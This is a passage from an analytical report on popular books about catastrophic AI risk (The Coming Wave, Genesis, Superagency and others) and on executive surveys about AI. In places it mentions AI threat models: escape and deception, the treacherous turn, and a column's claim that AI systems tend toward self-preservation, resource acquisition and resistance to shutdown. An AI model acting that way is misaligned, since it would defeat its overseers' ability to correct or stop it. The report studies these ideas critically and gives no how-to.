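The case for the looser meaning is that it introduced a good question to managers who would never have read a book on superintelligence: what is this system maximising, and is that what we want? A hospital manager can ask it without having a view on the future of AI. In the health-care case, asking it led to a remedy that removed most of the measured bias. A manager who understands why cost was a poor measure of need also understands an important part of Russell's argument.

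The objection is that the health-care algorithm was a comparatively easy alignment problem. The researchers had medical records that measured illness separately from the score, they could say what they wanted the system to find, and the manufacturer could replace the target. People supervising a system more capable than they are cannot count on any of these advantages. Someone who has corrected a badly chosen target may conclude that alignment takes only careful specification and a good audit, but Russell doubts that people can write the specification, and Hendrycks's textbook covers systems that might deceive the auditor.

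Christian's broad use of "alignment" did more good than harm, because he kept asking what the system was really pursuing and told readers that the problem gets harder as systems grow more capable. Using the word to mean agreement with principles or with strategy is harder to defend, because a company can achieve both without asking what its system is really pursuing. In 2018, a supplier could have truthfully told a hospital that the cost-based algorithm was aligned with its savings plan and with its promise to ignore race.

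## Containment, misuse and loss of control in books that made catastrophe central

After ChatGPT's release, several authors wrote books for leaders about harms such as an engineered pandemic or an AI that nobody can switch off. These would be much harder to put right than a hospital algorithm with the wrong target, which the hospital can replace. Most of these authors had built AI, invested in it or reported on it for years. They devoted more space to catastrophe than most ethics guides and strategy books did, but they disagreed about its likely cause, and few of them suggested much that an ordinary company could do.

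### Three dangers and their remedies

Readers can easily confuse three dangers that these books describe:

- *Misuse:* people use AI to do great harm, as when a terrorist gets help with a pathogen.
- *Spread:* a dangerous capability becomes so cheap and common that nobody can control who has it.
- *Loss of control:* an AI acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it, and they can't stop it.

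A remedy for one danger can make another worse. An AI that does exactly what its user wants is under control, but it would also obey a user who wants to kill people. A developer that keeps a model on its own computers can refuse dangerous requests and cut off a customer, but it loses that power once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Keeping the weights private limits spread and misuse, but it doesn't help if the model has the wrong goal, and it gives great power to whoever holds the weights.

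### Why Suleyman expects dangerous technology to spread

*The Coming Wave* appeared in September 2023, a little over three months after the statement on extinction. Suleyman was then running Inflection AI, a chatbot company he had co-founded after leaving Google. The argument that Suleyman and Bhaskar, in *The Coming Wave*, make has roughly four premises:

1. Almost every important technology gets cheaper and easier to use, and then it spreads.
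2. AI and synthetic biology, the engineering of living things, are especially hard to contain. They have countless uses, improve quickly, increasingly act on their own and let a few people affect a great many.
3. Nobody will hold back voluntarily, because governments fear their rivals, companies want profits and researchers want to publish.
4. Some of the people who obtain these powers will use them to do harm, or will do harm by accident.

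*Conclusion:* without much stronger controls, a catastrophe becomes more likely as the technology spreads.

History mostly supports the claim that useful technologies spread, though Mitcham and Fuchs, in *AI’s Wave*, expect professional historians to find the image of waves simplistic. Suleyman and Bhaskar discuss some exceptions themselves. According to the extracts in Principus' *Mustafa Suleyman, Michael Bhaskar*, they say deliberate policy contained nuclear weapons, helped by the weapons' complexity and expense. They also mention the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

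Expense is much less of a barrier in biology. The cost of reading a human genome fell from $1 billion in 2003 to well under $1,000 in 2022, and a machine that prints DNA costs a few tens of thousands of dollars. Suleyman recalls a professor warning at a seminar that one person probably already "has the capacity to kill a billion people". The warning may be too strong, since printing DNA is only one step in making a virus that works and spreads.

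A simple calculation shows why spread matters so much. The numbers are an illustration and don't come from the book. Suppose $n$ people have the means to cause a catastrophe, and each has an independent probability $p$ of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is:

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If $p$ is one in a million, the yearly chance is 0.001% with ten such people, about 1% with 10,000 and about 63% with a million. The chance rises because more people have access, even if none of them becomes more malicious or reckless. Better defences would lower $p$, so the danger depends on whether defences improve as fast as access spreads.

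Suleyman and Bhaskar see no safe way to stop developing the technology. A government might have to monitor its whole population to keep anyone from getting these tools, and a society that gave up new technology might stagnate and collapse. They call this the dilemma and look for a "narrow path" between catastrophe and a surveillance state.

Their answer is containment, the ability to "monitor, curtail, control, and potentially even close down technologies". A chapter excerpt published by Rowe (2025) in *From the Page* adds that this ability should exist at any stage of development or deployment. The word can mislead people who know Bostrom's work, because he discussed confining a single machine. The title of Diplomatic Courier's review of *The Coming Wave*, *Keeping AIs in Their Box*, suggests the same picture. Suleyman's containment covers laws, treaties, company ownership and professional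 culture as well as engineering. Confining one model, even perfectly, would not control copies of another model that anyone can download.

### What Suleyman thinks about superintelligence

Suleyman has called the debate about superintelligence a distraction. Part of his objection is to treating AGI as an on-off switch, and he would rather discuss what systems will be able to do in the next few years. He and Bhaskar propose an intermediate stage, artificial capable intelligence (ACI), when an AI can achieve complex goals with little oversight. Their test is to give an AI $100,000 and ask it to make $1 million on Amazon within a few months. In 2023 they expected an AI to manage this entirely on its own within three to five years.

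The idea of ACI is useful to managers because a system with a bank account and an internet connection can do serious damage without being smarter than humanity. It also lets managers avoid a debate about definitions that might not be settled before the damage is done.

In 80,000 Hours' *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*, a 2023 podcast interview, Suleyman said that people in government dismissed talk of machines taking over as too speculative. Some had barely heard of AGI but knew about the paperclip thought experiment. He said national security officials responded much better to talk of misuse, which fitted the way they already thought about threats. He may well be right, but being hard to explain to officials doesn't make a danger less likely.

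Suleyman also disagreed with part of Bostrom's argument. He did not believe that merely training a much larger model would produce one that escaped, deceived people and gathered resources, and he called that idea anthropomorphic. He thought the main threat to the stability of states was the "proliferation of power". Near the end of the interview, the host, Rob Wiblin, asked whether misalignment was still urgent if it might become a problem within 10 or 20 years. Suleyman apologised for seeming to trivialise it, said he had been talking about tactics, and called for ten times as many people to work on it.

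That answer only partly resolves the difficulty, because he had earlier rejected the escape scenario itself, not just the habit of talking about it. The most consistent reading is that in 2023 he expected misuse and spread to cause trouble before loss of control did, but thought research on all three should start at once.

Suleyman lists autonomy among the features that make the technology hard to contain, but his book gives less guidance on loss of control than that position calls for. A reviewer on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, found one sentence advising against AI that improves itself or acts autonomously, and couldn't tell whether Suleyman considered this more important than a ban on using AI in election campaigns (*Book review*).

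### Ten steps, and who would have to take them

*The Coming Wave*, by Suleyman and Bhaskar, ends with ten steps towards containment. Most of these steps would lose their purpose if catastrophic risk were removed from the book, so the risk is clearly core to it by the deletion test. The test doesn't show whether the steps give an executive anything to do.

| Step | Who would mainly have to act |
|---|---|
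| An "Apollo program" for AI safety and biosafety | Governments and laboratories |
| Audits to check that safety measures work | Laboratories and outside auditors |
| Slowing development, for instance with controls on chip exports | Governments |
| Critics who help to build the technology | Critics with technical skills |
| Companies that combine profit with a wider purpose | AI developers |
| States that build technology and set standards | Governments |
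| International agreements, like the treaties on nuclear weapons | Governments |
| A culture in which researchers admit failures | Laboratories |
| A popular movement for containment | The public |
| Coherence, so that the other steps support each other | Nobody in particular |

An insurer that buys AI hardly appears in this table except as a group of citizens. Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that most of the threats he describes are for the state to address. The book offered more to military readers. A reviewer for Joint Force Quarterly (2025), an American defence journal, linked it to the need to anticipate what adversaries might unleash.

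Reviewers doubted that governments and laboratories could carry out the steps either. The Diplomatic Courier reviewer thought political inertia and geopolitics might well hinder them, and Mitcham and Fuchs found many of the proposals naive and unrealistic.

Their main example was the comparison with Apollo, and they drew on the economist Richard Nelson, who asked why a country that could put a man on the moon could not end poverty in its cities. A moon landing has a fixed goal and everyone can see whether it has succeeded, but people still disagree about what a safe AI would be. The LessWrong reviewer added that one central project might discourage unusual approaches when nobody knows which questions to ask.

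Mitcham and Fuchs also noticed that "we" in the book can mean its authors, AI researchers, the West or all of humanity. Suleyman concedes that no "we" exists that could act on his advice, and proposes to build one. His plan to limit open release has been compared to trying to stop rain by catching it in your hands. He told 80,000 Hours that this was a very good rebuttal and that people still needed to discuss the problem. His candour is welcome, but he did not answer the objection.

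Only one of Suleyman's steps is aimed at companies, asking them to combine profit with purpose, and his own career is discouraging evidence for it. He says that DeepMind's founders made an ethics and safety board a condition of selling to Google. He later spent two years setting up a Google ethics board with nine outside members and no legal power to block anything. It fell apart within about a week of its announcement, after protests over the appointment of the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. DeepMind had also planned to become a "global interest company", with a legal duty to consider everyone its decisions affected, but Google's parent company, Alphabet, became unwilling to go ahead after the board failed. If a founder with this much influence could not get a profitable company to accept modest oversight, asking other companies to do so is unlikely to achieve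 much without a law.

The book does ask executives to change their attitude. Suleyman describes showing a dozen technology founders and chief executives a picture of an angry mob from *The Simpsons* and warning them that "the pitchforks are coming", but they were unmoved. He blames such reactions on "pessimism aversion", the habit of avoiding conclusions that seem too dark, and says it is most common among people in secure and powerful positions.

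Suleyman is probably right about pessimism aversion in many boardrooms, but the diagnosis can also be an excuse for ignoring criticism. After the professor's warning about pathogens, people at the seminar asked whether dangerous viruses were hard to make and whether someone could secure the equipment. Suleyman describes this as griping and hedging, though both are sensible questions about how large the risk is. Mitcham and Fuchs ask whether Suleyman's own faith in the ten steps is a case of pessimism aversion.

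### War and human control in the two Kissinger books

Henry Kissinger, the former American secretary of state, wrote *The Age of AI* (2021) with Eric Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher before ChatGPT was released. Much of the book is about how AI changes knowledge and politics, but its discussion of security deals with a possible catastrophe. During the cold war, each side could roughly count the other's missiles, but rivals can't count software in the same way. An AI that recommends or carries out attacks may also leave leaders too little time to think.

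This danger is closest to what Vold and Harris call a structural risk, and it fits none of the three categories neatly. It can arise without anyone misusing the AI, even when the AI does just what its commanders ask. Kissinger and his co-authors want rival powers to talk regularly about the wars they hope to avoid, check their nuclear warning and command systems, create more time for decisions in a crisis, and limit the spread of military AI. These proposals would make little sense without the risk of catastrophe, so that risk is core to the book's security advice.

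*Genesis* came out in November 2024, a year after Kissinger's death, with Craig Mundie, formerly of Microsoft, as the third author. It deals more directly with loss of control. Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt ask whether people should become more like machines, for example through brain implants, or make machines more like people. They are wary of merging with machines, so they put much of their hope in alignment. They suggest that AI might learn the unwritten rules of human conduct by observing people, and that humanity should agree on a definition of human dignity to guide AI.

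Learning from behaviour resembles what Russell proposes in *Human Compatible*. Writing down a definition of dignity is closer to what he warns against, because a machine might follow the definition but miss the intended meaning. Diplomats and philosophers could still usefully debate the wording, since governments need some common language before they can agree on limits. Neither Kissinger book gives a company choosing software much practical guidance, except perhaps in the defence industry.

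### Nearer harms in *Mastering AI* and *Taming the Machine*

Jeremy Kahn, the AI editor of *Fortune*, gives extinction a definite but limited place in *Mastering AI* (2024). In a newsletter published the day the book came out, *AI could deliver us a superpowered future*, Kahn (2024) described the chance that a superintelligent AI would threaten humanity's existence as remote but above zero. He thought it wise to spend some effort on removing that risk, as long as this did not crowd out work on more immediate problems. He gave no figure, and readers could take "remote" to mean 1% or one in a million, which would justify very different amounts of effort.

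Kahn emphasises the risk that people will lose abilities. In *5 Dramatic Predictions for AI's Impact on Our Future*, he argues that people who let AI analyse and write for them will become worse at thinking, and that people who rely on chatbots for company may become worse at friendship. When MIT Sloan Management Review interviewed him for a podcast for managers, the hosts began by asking about risks. He talked about critical thinking, and extinction did not come up during the interview.

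*Mastering AI* recommends keeping human judgement central in war, policing, lending and welfare. It also calls for a national agency to oversee AI, an international body to set standards, and a tax on companies that automate, increase their sales and lay off workers. None of these recommendations depends on superintelligence, so catastrophic risk is speculative in the book, although the military advice comes close to the concerns of *The Age of AI*. The Kirkus Reviews reviewer called the book fair-minded but thought it was weakest on how to put its solutions into practice.

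That criticism applies less to Kahn's advice to employers. He reports that NASA found people very bad at watching over automated systems that usually work. Nothing it tried kept people alert except introducing faults at random intervals. Kahn suggests that companies use simulations to teach staff how an AI system fails and what to do when it does.

A company could apply NASA's finding by mixing known errors into the work its reviewers check. If they catch 60 out of 100, the company can roughly estimate that they catch 60% of similar errors in their normal work, and it can repeat the test after launch. The test won't reveal errors that nobody at the company can recognise, or a system that hides what it is doing. Even so, Kahn's advice about a modest everyday problem offers managers more steps to take against loss of control than the whole programme of containment does.

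Watson's *Taming the Machine* (2024) is unusual because Kogan Page, a publisher of business books, published it with an endorsement from Jaan Tallinn, a major funder of research on existential risk. The chapters on value alignment and AGI concern loss of control, while others cover security and synthetic media, where misuse is the more obvious worry. The chapter right after value alignment is called "Corporate Egregores". In occultism, an egregore is a group mind that takes on a life of its own. The comparison may help managers who have seen a company pursue a target that none of its staff would have chosen.

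The publisher's description on the Watson page makes a more familiar pitch, listing threats to the reader's livelihood, data and privacy and promising to "supercharge" performance safely. The difference between the chapters and the sales copy suggests that a business publisher was willing to print a chapter on alignment but did not expect it to sell the book. The Irish Tech News reviewer found little practical guidance but admitted that he might have missed it, so the verdict on the book stays between core and speculative.

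### The case for wide deployment in *Superagency*

In *Superagency* (2025), Reid Hoffman and Greg Beato sort opinion about AI into four camps. "Doomers" fear that superintelligent machines will destroy humanity. "Gloomers" worry about nearer-term harms, such as job losses and disinformation, and want strict rules. "Zoomers" want to develop AI as fast as possible with little regulation. Hoffman and Beato belong to the "Bloomers", who are optimistic but want the public to take part in shaping the technology.

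The labels are easy to remember, but they sort people largely by mood. Suleyman doesn't fit them well, because he expects enormous benefits, fears catastrophe and wants strict controls while building AI himself. He told 80,000 Hours that asking whether someone is an optimist or a pessimist was a terrible way to frame the issue. The labels also make it easy to dismiss an argument because of its author's temperament, even though a "Doomer" who is gloomy by nature could still be right about instrumental convergence.

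Hoffman and Beato argue mainly for iterative deployment, which means releasing AI early, watching how people use it and correcting problems in the next version. They compare AI with the car, which became much safer over decades of use, partly because people learned from accidents. They think slow, cautious development has drawbacks too, since it delays medical advances and leaves fewer people with experience of the technology.

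This argument is strong when someone notices the failure, the damage is limited, and the developer can change the product. Biased answers from a chatbot usually meet all three conditions. The damage from an engineered pandemic would not be limited, and a developer can't correct a model whose weights strangers have already copied. Loss of control is the hardest case, because Bostrom's treacherous turn is a failure that nobody notices in time. Yudkowsky and Soares build *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* around that possibility. Deployment gives defenders practice and better tools, which could lower $p$ in the calculation above, but it also raises $n$.

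*Superagency* advises deploying AI widely mainly because of its benefits, so the advice would still hold without the passages on doom. The book therefore treats catastrophic risk as speculative, even though Hoffman and Beato make an effort to answer people who fear it.

### What these books leave a company to do

| Book | Danger that gets most attention | Main task for an ordinary company | Place of catastrophic risk |
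|---|---|---|---|
| *The Age of AI* (2021) | War that moves too fast for leaders | Almost none | Core |
| *The Coming Wave* (2023) | Spread, and the misuse that follows | Support audits and regulation | Core |
| *Mastering AI* (2024) | Loss of human skills | Keep people in charge of serious decisions, and train them | Speculative |
| *Taming the Machine* (2024) | Many, including loss of control | Govern its AI responsibly | Between core and speculative |
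| *Genesis* (2024) | Loss of control and rivalry between states | Almost none | Core |
| *Superagency* (2025) | None of the three, because delay is the greater worry | Use AI widely and learn from it | Speculative |

The three books clearly rated core give an ordinary company the least to do, while *Mastering AI* and *Superagency* contain advice that a manager could start following next week. This is partly because governments and laboratories have most of the power over catastrophic risk, and Suleyman would have misled his readers by pretending otherwise. The LessWrong reviewer presumed that people are better off understanding more, but found "depressingly little" that the book's intended readers could do.

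Suleyman and Bhaskar's argument implies duties for some companies that are not AI laboratories. A company that makes DNA to order can screen its customers' orders. A cloud provider can find out who is renting enough computing power to train a very large model. A bank or an industrial firm can demand evidence of outside audits before signing a contract, which would give laboratories a commercial reason to accept audits. Executives at these companies would have to work out these duties themselves, because the book is addressed mostly to other readers.

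### Expertise and self-interest

Many of these authors make money from AI. Suleyman ran Inflection when *The Coming Wave* came out and joined Microsoft the following year. Schmidt has invested in AI and defence companies. Hoffman co-founded Inflection with Suleyman, sat on OpenAI's board until 2023 and has long been a director of Microsoft. He and Schmidt provided endorsements for *The Coming Wave*. The paperback identifies Hoffman as a co-founder of LinkedIn but not of Inflection.

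Authors outside the big technology companies have smaller interests at stake. Watson advises organisations on AI and works on standards for certifying it. Kahn depends on access to people such as Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, whom he interviewed for his book. The newsletter that announced the book also offered readers half-price admission to a *Fortune* conference on AI.

On a sympathetic reading, insiders know things that other people don't. The Kirkus Reviews reviewer thought Suleyman was fearful because of his expertise. He had watched AI progress faster than even people close to it expected and had seen senior executives dismiss the risks in private, neither of which an outsider could have reported.

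On the less flattering reading, a warning about AI's enormous power is also an advertisement for it. *The AGI Mythology*, from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, describes companies that centre their pitch to investors on AGI's transformative effects. A writer for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) remarked that Suleyman, like most AI executives, was "no stranger to hyperbole". By then Suleyman was leading Microsoft's superintelligence project, less than three years after complaining about the obsession with superintelligence.

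Suleyman's recommendations are better judged individually than by choosing between these readings. Restricting the open release of future models, as he wanted, would protect companies like his from competition from free models. He admitted this to 80,000 Hours, calling it "a bit of a total conflict of interest" and saying he hoped other people would make the same case. Wiblin, who runs no AI company, said he agreed. In the same interview, Suleyman called for compulsory audits of the size of new models and for legal limits on help with weapons. Those rules would have cost Inflection money and restricted what it could sell, though large companies can usually afford such costs more easily than small ones.

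Suleyman's defence of building AI at all deserves more suspicion. Wiblin asked whether Inflection was speeding up a race that Suleyman wanted to slow down in his book, since the company planned to train models up to 100 times larger than the best of the day. Suleyman replied that strong incentives would lead others to build such models anyway, and that taking part gave him influence, for instance over the voluntary commitments that seven companies had made at the White House. All seven could give the same answer, and then none of them would slow down.

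Readers can't settle the disagreement between the books by appealing to self-interest. Suleyman and Hoffman founded the same company and had money in the same technology, but Suleyman wrote that its uncontrolled spread could bring catastrophe, while Hoffman wrote that wide use would make it safer.

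## What is known about the books' influence on executives and companies

Hoffman and Suleyman gave executives opposite advice about the spread of AI, but there is little evidence that executives acted on either. Publishers can point to bestseller lists and prizes, and pollsters have found chief executives who think AI could destroy humanity. It doesn't follow that the books gave them the idea. Before a book changes what a company does, it has to get through four stages:

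1. *Circulation:* executives come across the book, a summary of it or a recommendation.
2. *Reading:* they read enough to meet its argument.
3. *Belief:* the argument changes their minds.
4. *Conduct:* their company does something it would not otherwise have done.

A made-up example shows how little circulation reveals about conduct. Suppose a book sells 100,000 copies and executives at different companies buy 5% of them. Half of those executives read it, a tenth of the readers change their minds about catastrophic risk, and a tenth of those change something at work:

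$$100{,}000 \times 0.05 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 25$$

In that case, the book would have affected 25 companies. If each of the last three shares were doubled, it would have affected 200 with the same sales. Nobody seems to have measured these shares for any book on AI.

### Prizes, reading lists and summaries

Reliable sales figures for these books are hard to find, so this report relies on prizes and bestseller lists instead. By those measures, Suleyman and Bhaskar's *The Coming Wave* did very well. Penguin, its British publisher, advertises it as a *New York Times* and *Sunday Times* bestseller that was shortlisted for the *Financial Times* business book prize. Its American publisher also lists an award from *Inc.* and a place among *CEO Magazine*'s books of the year.

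Worley, a US Air Force captain who reviewed the book for *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, found it overly alarmist and thought it unlikely to attract a wide audience beyond technologists. The bestseller lists count against that prediction but don't refute it, because they record how many people bought a book, not who those people were. Prize judges also reward a book for being interesting or well written, whether or not they accept its argument.

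Business schools recommend books too. Işık (2024), a professor of digital strategy and cybersecurity at the Swiss business school IMD, published an AI reading list for executives in April of that year. She recommended Russell's *Human Compatible* to everyone who needs an in-depth understanding of AI. She accurately described his main worry, that increasingly intelligent machines may do what people ask and not what they intend, and she mentioned superintelligence. But she wrote that most of his suggestions concern teaching machines human values, which leaves out his proposal that machines should stay uncertain about what people want.

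Işık found Russell's suggestions hard to apply. She praised a practical guide to AI projects, also on the list, for its tips and templates. She called a third book, which argues for reviving an older approach to AI, an "excellent antidote for the doomsday scenarios popularized in the media". An executive who read the whole list would have met a serious argument about losing control of AI and a book recommended for countering that worry, but one with time for a single book would probably have chosen the practical guide.

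Paid summaries shorten the argument further. The service getAbstract condenses a business book into about 15 minutes of reading. Its page for Kahn's *Mastering AI* includes the question "Will AI enrich or destroy humanity?", but the service recommends the book for what it says about human abilities, jobs, trust, privacy and democracy. Extinction, which Kahn treats as speculative, is not among the reasons getAbstract gives.

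getAbstract's summary of Ammanath tells subscribers that AI "can do only as humans direct". This may be the summariser's wording and not hers. It resembles a common reply to the paperclip argument, and it fails for the same reason.

Whether executives read the books is the least documented of the four stages. Surveys of executives rarely include questions about particular books. Apple's online store shows 165 customer ratings for *The Coming Wave*, but the ratings don't show whether those customers were executives.

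### What Nadella and Gates recommended

Two executives have said publicly which of these books influenced them. In 2021 Satya Nadella of Microsoft named Christian's *The Alignment Problem* as one of five books that had inspired him that year. *Brian Christian* (2021), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, quotes his reason. He thought the book helped with how to teach machines and what to teach them, a problem the whole industry urgently needed to solve. The other books included a biography of the philosopher Søren Kierkegaard and a study of how diversity improves groups, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella offers reading list for tech and leadership knowledge*.

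Nadella did recommend Christian's book, which put it in front of many managers, but his recommendation doesn't show that the book changed Microsoft. The company invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, before the book came out, and later invested more. Nadella might have made the later investments without reading the book, or he might have asked harder questions about safety because of it. His published remarks fit either possibility.

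In a 2023 essay, which the forum post *GatesNotes* quotes at length, Bill Gates wrote that Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* and Jeff Hawkins's *A Thousand Brains* had shaped his thinking about the risks of AI. He added that he didn't agree with everything in the books and that their views differed. He thought it possible that a machine could decide humans were a threat or simply stop caring about them, but he called the problem "no more urgent" than before the recent advances in AI, because none of those had brought strong AI substantially closer.

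So Gates had read about the control problem and took it seriously, but still put it off. He later chose *The Coming Wave* for a holiday reading list and called it "the book I recommend more than any other on AI". Slashdot's *Bill Gates Recommends Four Books That 'Make Sense of the World'* quotes him saying he recommends it to heads of state and business leaders. His review, quoted in BroBible's *Bill Gates Identifies The 'Three Main Risks'*, lists economic disruption as the first risk, followed by the control problem and bad actors.

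In his latest call to action, an essay covered by Fortune (2026) in August 2026, he urged governments to build new institutions before unemployment rises sharply and public trust erodes. He wrote that the questions AI raises are "too consequential to leave to a small group of technologists".

Gates's own statements are the best evidence that any of these books changed an executive's mind. But he is not typical of executives. He stopped running Microsoft long before he made these statements, reads far more than most chief executives, and had already publicly backed Bostrom's concern in 2015. His recommendation also helped the book, since both publishers now use his name to sell it.

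### Why the argument shrinks as it travels

In *Management Fashion* (1996), the management scholar Eric Abrahamson offered a theory of how ideas spread among managers. He defined a management fashion as a fairly short-lived collective belief that a certain technique is at the forefront of rational management. Consultants, business schools, management gurus and business publishers compete to supply such techniques by picking out promising ideas and making the case for them to managers. Managers want to look rational and up to date, so they may adopt a technique before anyone knows whether it works.

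The theory helps explain why some ideas about AI reached companies more easily than others. "Keep a human in the loop" is short enough for a slide, applies to almost any company and sounds sensible and modern. Bostrom's argument has four premises and ends with an unsolved problem, so it gives suppliers of management advice no technique to sell. They can leave it out, as many guides did, or use it to make another technique seem urgent.

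Gleb Tsipursky, who runs a consultancy called Disaster Avoidance Experts, took the second course in a column for *Entrepreneur*, *Industry's Top CEOs Say AI Has The Potential to Destroy Humanity*. The column begins with a poll of chief executives, then explains alignment, instrumental convergence and the intelligence explosion. His explanation is better than most in the business press. He describes a system that maximises production of some resource and comes to treat people as obstacles, and he lists self-preservation, resource acquisition and resistance to shutdown as strategies that most AI systems would share.

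But his first remedy is a culture of "responsible AI", with systems that are transparent, accountable and fair. A fair and well-documented system could still have the wrong goal. He also calls for safety research and a global dialogue, which address the problem more directly but leave an ordinary company little to do. Although the column opens with human extinction, its recommendations are roughly those a company would have found in an AI ethics guide.

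Abrahamson's theory is about techniques, so it applies to a warning only by analogy. An idea that becomes fashionable can also be right. Writers may simplify an idea for more ordinary reasons, such as a columnist's word limit.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in business ethics teaching

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published a book that gave business ethics teachers a harder problem. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and that people should therefore not build one. The book offers managers no techniques, and its message can't be turned into a programme for a risk committee without losing most of it.

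Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site run by the University of Texas at Austin, discussed Yudkowsky and Soares's book soon after it came out. The site declined to judge the central argument, noting that well-qualified experts disagree about whether superintelligence is feasible, whether it is near and whether it would end humanity. It also found the argument hard to assess because the book often relies on parables and science fiction, but acknowledged that anyone writing about a machine that doesn't exist yet is at a disadvantage.

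They felt qualified to assess one chapter, which deals with why people play down catastrophic risks. There they agreed with the book and matched its points to biases that the site already teaches:

- *Self-serving bias:* researchers and investors who stand to gain money or glory find it easy to set their doubts aside.
- *Optimism bias:* people overestimate the chance of a good result, and early researchers in a field tend to underestimate its difficulties.
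- *The tangible and the abstract:* an AI developer can easily picture losing to a competitor, but can hardly picture a takeover by a machine that nobody has built.

They added the sunk cost effect, the tendency to continue with a project because of what it has already cost.

This is a useful lesson for business students, who will meet the same biases in projects unrelated to AI. However, the biases explain why people might ignore a real danger. They don't show that the danger is real, so someone who thought Yudkowsky and Soares were wrong could still accept the whole list.

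The site's writers also went beyond their stated neutrality when they wrote that psychological factors were driving researchers and executives "recklessly forward". Calling a project reckless requires some view of how dangerous it is. Their position makes sense if they think the danger is too likely to ignore while experts disagree. That is a substantial conclusion, and they could have defended it openly. They were more pessimistic than the book about whether people would manage to delay superintelligence.

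They mistakenly wrote that many leading figures in the AI industry had signed the March 2023 call for a moratorium and then raced ahead. The heads of the leading laboratories actually signed the May statement on extinction, which didn't ask anyone to stop. The mistake makes the laboratory heads look more hypocritical than they were.

### The Yale poll of June 2023

The best-known evidence about executives' beliefs comes from 119 chief executives who answered questions at an online event held by Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, a professor at the Yale School of Management, on 12 June 2023. Egan's *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity*, published by CNN, reports that 34% said AI could destroy humanity in ten years, 8% said it could do so in five, and 58% said it could never happen and that they were "not worried". Sonnenfeld called the findings "pretty dark and alarming".

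The wording makes the result hard to interpret. "Could" covers anything from a one-in-a-million chance to a probable outcome, so the 42% who said yes did not necessarily expect a catastrophe. The reported answers also include no obvious option for an executive who thought AI might destroy humanity in thirty years, or who thought it possible but wasn't worried. Reporters soon described the result in stronger terms. Chief Executive's *At Yale CEO Event Honoring Steven Spielberg, Little Consensus On AI Future* said that 42% "expected it might" happen.

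On a separate question, Egan reports that 42% thought people were overstating the potential catastrophe and 58% thought they weren't. If everyone answered both questions, at least 16% of the executives, about 19 people, said both that AI could never destroy humanity and that talk of catastrophe was not overstated. They may have had a smaller catastrophe in mind or answered quickly. Chief Executive gives the same percentages for this question but describes them as 42% who thought AI could have catastrophic implications and 58% who didn't. Somebody probably reversed the meaning by dropping the word "overstated".

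The sample was also unusual. Taylor (2023) noted in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* that people could attend only by invitation. More than 250 leaders from business, government, media, universities and entertainment came to discuss AI and to honour the film director Steven Spielberg. The chief executives who answered ran companies as large as Walmart and Coca-Cola, but they had chosen to attend a discussion of AI. The sample of 119 wasn't random, and even a random sample of that size would have had a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. Tsipursky's column nevertheless placed the summit in Yale's "hallowed halls" and concluded that nearly half of the top business leaders took the risk of extinction seriously.

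Timing is the main reason not to credit books with the result. The poll took place 13 days after the statement on extinction, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google, had been warning television audiences since May. An executive could have picked up the idea from a brief news report. *The Coming Wave* came out three months after the poll, and *Mastering AI*, *Taming the Machine* and *Genesis* the following year, so none of them can have influenced it. *Superintelligence*, *Human Compatible* and *The Alignment Problem* were already available, and people who had read them may have been more willing to believe the news, but the pollsters apparently didn't ask about this.

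The same executives were enthusiastic about AI, and their beliefs about extinction don't seem to have slowed them down. Only 13% thought people were overstating AI's opportunities. Several described how they were already using it, and Walmart's chief executive said it often felt as though imagination was the only limit.

A year later, Sonnenfeld held another summit. *200 top CEOs reveal how AI is already transforming their sectors* (Sonnenfeld and Tian, 2024), an account of the event, describes a robot that makes tortilla chips for Chipotle and simulations that halved checkout times at the grocery chain Kroger. The risks it reports include rising compliance costs, attacks on AI models and the huge demand for electricity. Anne Neuberger, a White House security adviser, came closest to raising catastrophic risk. She wanted tests and human oversight before anyone used AI to run water systems,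 pipelines or railways.

### What later surveys asked

*CIOs and AI fears* reports a survey by Gartner, a research and advisory firm, of 114 chief information officers, the executives in charge of a company's computer systems. The survey is more informative than the Yale poll because it asked how concerned respondents were. The page has no date, but it quotes the extinction statement, so the survey took place after May 2023. Gartner defined an existential threat in nearly the same words as Bostrom, as something that could annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or limit its potential. Bostrom's definition, however, requires the loss of potential to be permanent and drastic, which is a much stricter standard.

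On that definition, 72% had slight or moderate concern about an existential threat from AI, 19% had none, and at most 9% had more. Yet 67% agreed completely or somewhat with the extinction statement, so at least 58% endorsed it without being more than moderately concerned. These answers are consistent, since a person can want governments to guard against an unlikely disaster, as people do with asteroids. But agreement with the statement is therefore a poor measure of fear, and the Yale result may be equally poor.

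Later surveys of executives have mostly asked about subjects other than catastrophic risk, such as whether executives could lose their jobs over AI. In a Harris Poll for Dataiku, a company that sells AI software, 74% of chief executives thought they could lose their jobs within two years if AI didn't produce results (Fortune, 2025). In a survey covered by the World Economic Forum (2026), half of chief executives believed their job stability depended on getting AI right in 2026.

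Axios' *Even the CEOs are worried about AI now* (2026) reported a February 2026 poll of 142 American chief executives by the Conference Board, a business research group, and the Business Council, an association of chief executives. Sixty per cent named AI or new technology as a top concern, making it the most common concern for the first time since the question was introduced in 2024. According to CIO Dive, the executives saw AI as the biggest risk to their industries, ahead of geopolitics and cyberattacks.

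According to Inc. Arabia, executives worried that they would spend too little on AI and fall behind, or spend too much and waste the money. The share planning to increase capital spending rose from 22% to 35% in the same quarter, which would be an odd response to a fear of losing control of AI.

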